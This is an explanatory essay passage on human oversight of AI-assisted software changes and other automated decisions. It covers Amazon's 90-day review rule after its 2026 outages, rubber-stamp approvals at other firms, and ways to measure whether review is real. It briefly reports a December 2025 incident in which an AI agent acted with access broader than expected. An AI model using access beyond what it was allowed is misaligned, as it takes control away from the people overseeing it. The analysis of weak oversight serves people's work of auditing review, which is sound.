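In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference, Roytburg writes, before the meeting the document was written for. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

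The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*), and in its own statement it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools "false". Amazon also said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code.

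But other reports describe a different rule, which Amazon's denial doesn't clearly cover. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff about temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important systems. For 90 days, each change to about 335 systems that directly affect customers would need two reviews and written documentation. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* includes ordering and payments among these systems.

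Both accounts can be true, because a rule that covers every change to a critical system includes changes by engineers who use AI without singling them out. If both are true, Amazon chose the more sensible design. Engineers would have an incentive to hide their use of AI if it triggered extra review, while everybody can see which system a change affects. A rule about AI-written code would also have missed the incident Amazon described, because the mistake there was in the advice.

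Amazon's cloud business, which the company says had no part in the March incidents, had separately tightened review after a December 2025 incident involving an AI agent and an engineer whose access was broader than expected. The company blamed the access settings and, according to The Stack, introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", but it didn't say who counts as a peer.

Neither Amazon nor the press seems to have published how much of senior engineers' time the extra review took. If each of the 335 systems has ten changes a week and each extra review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 1,117 hours a week. That would require 40 engineers spending 70 percent of an eight-hour day on reviews, five days a week. A company of Amazon's size can find 40 engineers, but it had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human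 oversight over AI code* objected that Amazon wanted more oversight from fewer people.

The 90-day limit made the extra work easier to accept and gave Amazon time to develop more lasting safeguards. It also means the evidence covers only the period just after a scare, when people are most willing to tolerate extra steps. No public data show whether the second reviewers found any problems.

### Other software teams

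Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports hearing about other software companies that have had no recent scare. Some reviewers there approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, and colleagues who still read closely feel overloaded. These are anecdotes, but they fit the records of the software company studied by He and colleagues, where approvals without a comment roughly doubled per reviewer.

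Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80 percent of it. If reviewers' total working time had stayed the same, code that once got an hour of review would now get seven and a half minutes.

Anthropic added an AI reviewer that comments on changes but can't approve them. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's changes with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Reviewers therefore have more to work with, but the increase doesn't show that people read more closely, because the 54 percent includes the AI's comments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Claude Code team was also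 using human approval based on risk, to spend less time on manual review without causing more incidents.

The customer service company Intercom approves over 19 percent of its code changes with no human reviewer, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*. This at least makes the amount of human review visible. If Intercom had required a person to click "approve" on every change, its records would show 100 percent human approval, and nobody could tell from them which changes a person had read.

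### How to tell real review from routine approval

The cases differ in whether anyone had to review, and in what their records can show.

| Case | Was review mandatory? | Who measured | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's bulk denials | Yes, by law in many states | Cigna, in records seen by ProPublica | Seconds per case, denials per doctor |
| Claude Code | No, unless an employer required it | Anthropic | Sessions without approval, turns interrupted |
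| Codex inside OpenAI | Users could choose a mode without prompts | Trębacz and colleagues | Actions that would have needed a person |
| Cursor | Users could choose a mode with fewer prompts | Gomes and McPeak | Chats with at least one interruption |
| Amazon's critical retail systems | Yes, by a reported company rule | Nobody, publicly | None for review itself, only outages |
| Intercom's code | Not for every change | Intercom | Changes with no human reviewer |

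None of these measures counts the mistakes that people caught. An article on Mondaq distinguishes between a policy commitment, the mechanism that carries it out and the record that it worked. An approval log is part of that record, but it shows only that somebody approved, not what they looked at or why they agreed. A deployer or inspector can learn more from the time spent per case, the override rate and reviewers' results on planted errors.

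#### Time per case

Review times are easy to record, and a very short one is almost conclusive evidence that the reviewer did not read the file, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that they did, because a reviewer can open a file and leave the desk. If a manager sets a minimum of two minutes, some reviewers will leave each file open for two minutes and read something else.

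Averages can also mislead. If a reviewer spends two seconds on each of 90 files and ten minutes on each of another ten, the average is about a minute per file. This split could be sensible if the ten were the difficult ones, or it could mean that 90 people got no review. An inspector should therefore ask for the time spent on each case and look for large groups of decisions signed at the same moment. The inspector should also ask what share of files the reviewer opened at all, which for PXDX would apparently have been close to zero.

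Cigna's scorecards show another danger. The same figures that could reveal hurried review can cause it, if managers use them to reward speed.

#### Override rate

A very low override rate is a warning sign, but a rate that looks right can also be misleading. If the system gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 2 percent, but a careless reviewer who overrides one case in fifty at random has the same rate and leaves almost all the mistakes in place.

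Managers can easily push the override rate up or down. A target like the one STAT reported at naviHealth lowers it. Colorado's rules give employers a reason to raise it, and reviewers who have to produce a few overrides a month will probably choose cases where an override makes no difference.

Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. Suppose a provider updates its hiring software and the share of garbled transcripts triples. Attentive reviewers should start to override more rejections. If the rate stays the same, they probably aren't listening to the recordings. Differences between reviewers are also informative if they get similar cases. When one loan officer overrides 6 percent of refusals and a colleague overrides none, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly, though the figures don't show which.

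#### Planted errors

Of these measures, planted errors come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes, as Anthropic's test with disguised commands shows. They are also the easiest to rig, because somebody has to choose the errors. A deployer that wants a good score can plant errors that every reviewer will catch, such as a birth year of 1875 on a loan application. The score is more informative if an outsider picks the errors from mistakes the system has made.

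Reviewers can also rig the result. Planted files often have something in common, such as an invented employer or a missing case number, and reviewers will soon warn each other about it. They may then catch 95 percent of the planted errors while giving little attention to real files. The deployer can make this harder by planting errors in copies of real files and regularly changing the kinds of error.

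The timing of the test also matters. A deployer that plants errors in a quiet week learns what its reviewers can do when they have time. Cigna's doctors might have passed such a test if they had been given a single file and ten minutes to read it. To learn how reviewers perform under pressure, the deployer has to plant errors in the busiest week of the year without warning the reviewers' managers, who might otherwise lighten the load for a few days.
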